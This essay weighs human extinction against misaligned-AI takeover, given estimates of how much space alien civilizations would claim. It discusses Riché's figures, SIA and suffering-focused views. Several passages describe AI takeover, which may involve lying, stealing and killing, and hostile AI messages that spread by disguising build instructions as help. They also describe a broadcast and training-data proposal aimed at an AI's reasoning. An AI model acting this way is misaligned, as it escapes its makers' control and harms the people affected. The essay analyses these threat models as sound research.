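### How much others would take

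Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, tried to estimate d and work out what it implies for people who want to improve the far future. He used two existing estimates of how common expanding civilizations are, treating Finnveden's as the cautious one and that of Tristan Cook, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, as his best guess. To get a value of d from Cook's results, he measured areas on the published graphs in pixels.

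The answer depends on which possible worlds we give most weight. Causal decision theory counts only the effects that your own action causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what your action tells you about the actions of others. In a large enough universe, some of those others are exact copies of you, who will choose as you do. A crowded world contains more copies, so your choice affects more places there, but each copy's civilization gets less space. Riché's preferred weighting takes both into account:

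| How possible worlds are weighted | Cautious estimate of d | Best guess for d |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring copies | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| By number of copies, as SIA does | probably slightly above 64% | 90% |
| By number of copies and the resources each would get | 64% | 84% |

If a is 0.5, the loss from extinction ranges from 0.55 in the most crowded case to more than 0.99 in the emptiest.

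Two of Cook's example worlds differ greatly in the resources a civilization from Earth could use. In the world that best predicts our observations, that civilization would get only about 0.1% of the space in our future light cone, the region that light leaving here now could ever reach. In the world that someone who wants the most good in total should bet on, it would get 31%, because there are far fewer expanding civilizations. Each decision in that world therefore affects more space.

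Hanson and colleagues' model implies an even higher d than Riché's best guess. In the model, grabby civilizations stop expanding only where they meet one another, so they would eventually take nearly everything we left, and d would be close to 1.

Riché thinks his figures may be too low because another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after us, in the one or two billion years the planet has left. This could make our extinction less of a loss even if we are alone in the universe. But if human intelligence was a hard step, a second species is unlikely to evolve it in time. His figures could also be too high, because neighbors might arrive up to 40 billion years later than we would have, when many stars have burned out. Riché roughly guesses that this delay would lower his 84% to 79%.

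He also argues that someone unsure which decision theory is right should act mostly on the evidential one, because there are so many copies that they outweigh everything else in the average. Anyone who objects to SIA because it favors crowded universes without limit should be wary of this argument for the same reason.

### What Riché concludes about priorities

Riché multiplies a d of 84% by an a of 90% and concludes that others would recover about 75% of the value of our future. He then estimates how much good four kinds of work would do. In his model, an aligned civilization that expands is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. His optimistic scenario gives alignment a 50% chance and assumes that half of all misaligned AIs expand:

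| Aim | Gain if others recover nothing | Gain if they recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from nuclear or biological weapons | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.12 |
| Make whatever expands from Earth more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Divide effort equally between survival and alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 |

(The gains are for equal amounts of effort, on the assumption that a probability is easiest to change when it is near 50%.)

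The 75% is a share of our average future, which includes the possibility that our own AI is misaligned. In this scenario, two-thirds of the civilizations that could expand from Earth are aligned, so our average future is worth 0.67 if a good future is worth 1. If we went extinct, other civilizations would recover 0.5. Extinction would therefore lose a quarter of the value of our average future, but half the value of a good one.

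The model also assumes that aliens have about as much trouble with alignment as we do. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, alignment has a 1% chance of success, and other civilizations would recover only 0.015. If alignment is that hard for everyone, most expanding civilizations are misaligned AIs, and their presence does little to make up for our extinction.

Riché calls the second aim in the table "Plan B". Developers might train early AI systems to prefer not to settle space, and remove that preference once the systems reliably accept correction. But if an AI took over, its training would have failed in some important way, so it might also have failed to instill this preference.

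More speculatively, Riché suggests that some safety work could do harm. Early misaligned AIs might be strong enough to kill us but too weak to expand into space. If we contained them without learning to align their successors, we might avoid extinction only to have a stronger AI take over. Riché thinks this harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Containment would keep people alive and could let them use the early systems for alignment research.

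One reader asked Riché whether we might as well release a misaligned AI, since this seems similar to letting other civilizations take over. Riché considers releasing one strongly negative. In the model, such an AI would also take space that other civilizations could have used.

An astrobiologist objected that estimates of alien civilizations are far too speculative to guide large donations. Another reader replied that uncertainty about the effect of aliens doesn't justify treating that effect as zero. The reader argued that if we have no idea how large the effect is, we can't say whether preventing extinction does good or harm overall.

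Some people put the quality of the future first without considering aliens. In a *Discussion Thread* for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that AI risk is almost entirely about how good the future is if intelligence from Earth survives, whether or not humans do. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects can rival preventing existential catastrophes, even for someone who cares mainly about the far future. Part of its argument concerns how likely moral views are to converge and how much better the best futures would be than ordinary ones.

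### Whether aliens would share our values

In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché argues for a high value of a. He considers only the people or other beings who shape what an expanding civilization becomes. On Earth, these might be between 10 and 10,000 people with influence over AI. He describes a series of contests that such a group and its ancestors have to win, between kinds of biochemistry, planets, species, regions, countries and companies, and finally between individuals for influence over superintelligent AI. Carbon-based life in water probably wins the first contest, and social predators with large brains probably win the contest between species. If the same kinds of competitor win everywhere, the survivors should resemble one another more than aliens chosen at random would.

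He also argues that we know so little about what any civilization will do in billions of years that we should expect ours to be about average. He guesses that others would produce 95% to 99% as much value as we would from the same resources, although his 80% range is 25% to 200%.

Riché leaves out the arguments against his view, and some are strong. The contests select for reaching space quickly, so we can learn little from them about what the winners will do with a galaxy. If there are no moral facts for every civilization to discover, our descendants are more likely than aliens to share our values. The astrobiologist also worries that intelligent aliens might not be conscious. A universe full of unconscious machines might be worth nothing, in which case a would be 0 and our extinction would be as great a loss with neighbors as without them.

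Even aliens with excellent values might not fully replace us. Someone who values a variety of species and cultures for its own sake would count our extinction as a loss even if aliens used every galaxy well.

### Whether a misaligned AI could be better or worse than nothing

Researchers also disagree about m. According to Riché, Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that a misaligned superintelligence might create something valuable, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have raised the possibility that it would do harm.

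An AI from Earth might have better values than aliens because people would have tried to train it to be kind. But people would also have trained it not to take over, so an AI that took over would be one they had failed to control. Taking over might also require lying, stealing and killing, which would make the AIs that succeed less likely to have good values. In the example where d is 0.8 and a is 0.5, a takeover is worse than extinction unless the AI's use of space is worth at least 0.4. If its use is worth −0.5, the loss from a takeover rises from 1 to 1.5.

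People who give priority to reducing suffering have to compare different quantities. If our expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents, extinction in an empty universe would reduce suffering. But if others would take 64% of the space, our expansion would reduce total suffering as long as they would cause more than 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, times as much per galaxy as we would. (Finnveden gives a threshold of 1.4, which matches the rounded 70% in his summary.)

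There are arguments on both sides about whether our descendants or a misaligned AI would cause more suffering. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth. But conscious descendants might create more minds that can suffer, and their enemies might threaten what they care about. The answer also depends on the kind of misalignment. An AI that filled galaxies with unconscious machinery might cause little suffering, whereas one that experimented on vast numbers of minds could cause far more than we would.

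Even someone who thought extinction would reduce suffering would have good reasons not to promote it. It would violate almost everyone else's values, and attempts to cause it could lead to other disasters that people survive. Their moral view might also be wrong.

### Meeting other expanders

The comparison so far assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, but Finnveden points out that later arrivals might want to fight over it. He estimates that our expansion would raise the number of civilizations arriving from one to two in 1.7% of the space we could reach. That is more than a third as much space as we would reach first.

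Whether expanding civilizations would fight depends partly on whether attack is easier than defense. Phil Torres expects most civilizations to attack their neighbors for fear of being attacked. Anders Sandberg suggests that defenders might be able to destroy everything an attacker wants, leaving no reason to attack. Civilizations could also trade. If a neighbor were experimenting on conscious minds, we might offer it something in return for using some form of anesthetic.

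Such a meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, but Cook thinks we may soon influence how it goes. If humanity hands control to an AI, that AI's values and commitments could become permanent, so its designers should try to make destructive conflicts less likely. An AI could also be well aligned with its makers but bad at bargaining, and m and a wouldn't account for the resulting damage.

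*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some technologies, such as self-replicating machines or a collapse of the vacuum, might be able to destroy a whole galaxy even if nobody is hostile. Settling the galaxy could create hundreds of thousands of independent societies, any of which might cause such a disaster. If 100,000 societies each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, we should expect one disaster every 10,000 years. The essay concludes that extremely effective government would be needed before interstellar settlement begins. Aligned AI might help us govern that well, but it couldn't protect us from a vacuum collapse started by our neighbors, because the collapse could spread at nearly the speed of light.

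### Hostile messages

A misaligned AI could spread faster by radio than by probe. It might send instructions for building a copy of itself, disguised as something useful, and take over any civilization that followed them. The new copy could then send the message on.

We are unlikely to receive such a message from a newly visible expanding civilization. In the world that best predicts our observations in Cook's model, the chance that light from one will first reach us in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million. This figure doesn't cover civilizations that send messages without expanding, or signals that are already arriving unnoticed. Cook also cites a much higher estimate by Barnett, who puts the chance that the search for alien signals directly causes human extinction within 1,000 years at 0.1% to 0.2% but calls this figure "non-robust".

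A proposal that circulated in November 2025 treats Earth, rather than aliens, as the possible attacker. We would use existing transmitters to warn other civilizations that humans may soon build a misaligned AI. We would tell them not to run or build anything based on later signals from Earth until they had checked that no such AI was in control here. Suggested targets include Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away.

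The warning would be much more useful against probes than against messages. Probes that left now at 90% of light speed would reach Andromeda nearly 280,000 years after the warning. But a message the AI sent ten years after the warning would arrive only ten years after it.

The proposal is also meant to influence the AI. If other civilizations expected an attack, the AI would gain less by taking over. We could ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give it a reason to spare us. But the AI might doubt that anyone was listening. A text meant to affect its reasoning could also reach it through its training data, without being broadcast.

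Critics argue that sending a warning detectable at such distances would take an enormous amount of energy, and that old civilizations with probes nearby would already know what was happening here. If we did build aligned AI, the warning might make others distrust our later messages.

The proposal also repeats Christiano's argument for listening to alien messages as a last resort. If we were sure to build a misaligned AI, we might do better to accept an AI from aliens who had solved alignment. This would make sense only if the future under the alien AI were worth more than m. We would also have to be right that our own efforts were bound to fail, since hostile aliens would write their message to look like help.

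### What depends on SIA and the far future

High estimates of d come mainly from SIA, or from decision theories that give similar answers. Cook's SSA calculation gives about an 85% chance that no other civilization will expand into the region we could affect, so d averages at most 0.15. With an a of 0.5, the loss from extinction is then at least 0.925, compared with 1 for a takeover by an AI whose future is worth nothing. Cook also finds that someone who wants the highest average welfare, rather than the largest total, should mostly act as if we are alone.

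The size of the difference between an AI takeover and extinction therefore depends heavily on SIA, but their ranking doesn't. If a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing and aliens' futures are worth at least something, a takeover is never better than extinction. The ranking can reverse only if the AI's future has some value or the aliens' futures do harm.

The comparison also matters only to people who give great weight to the far future, because neighbors would probably take hundreds of millions of years to reach the space we left empty. For someone mainly concerned with people alive today and their grandchildren, an AI that killed everyone would be equally terrible whether or not it then expanded. Such a person could decide how much effort to put into alignment without knowing whether other civilizations exist.
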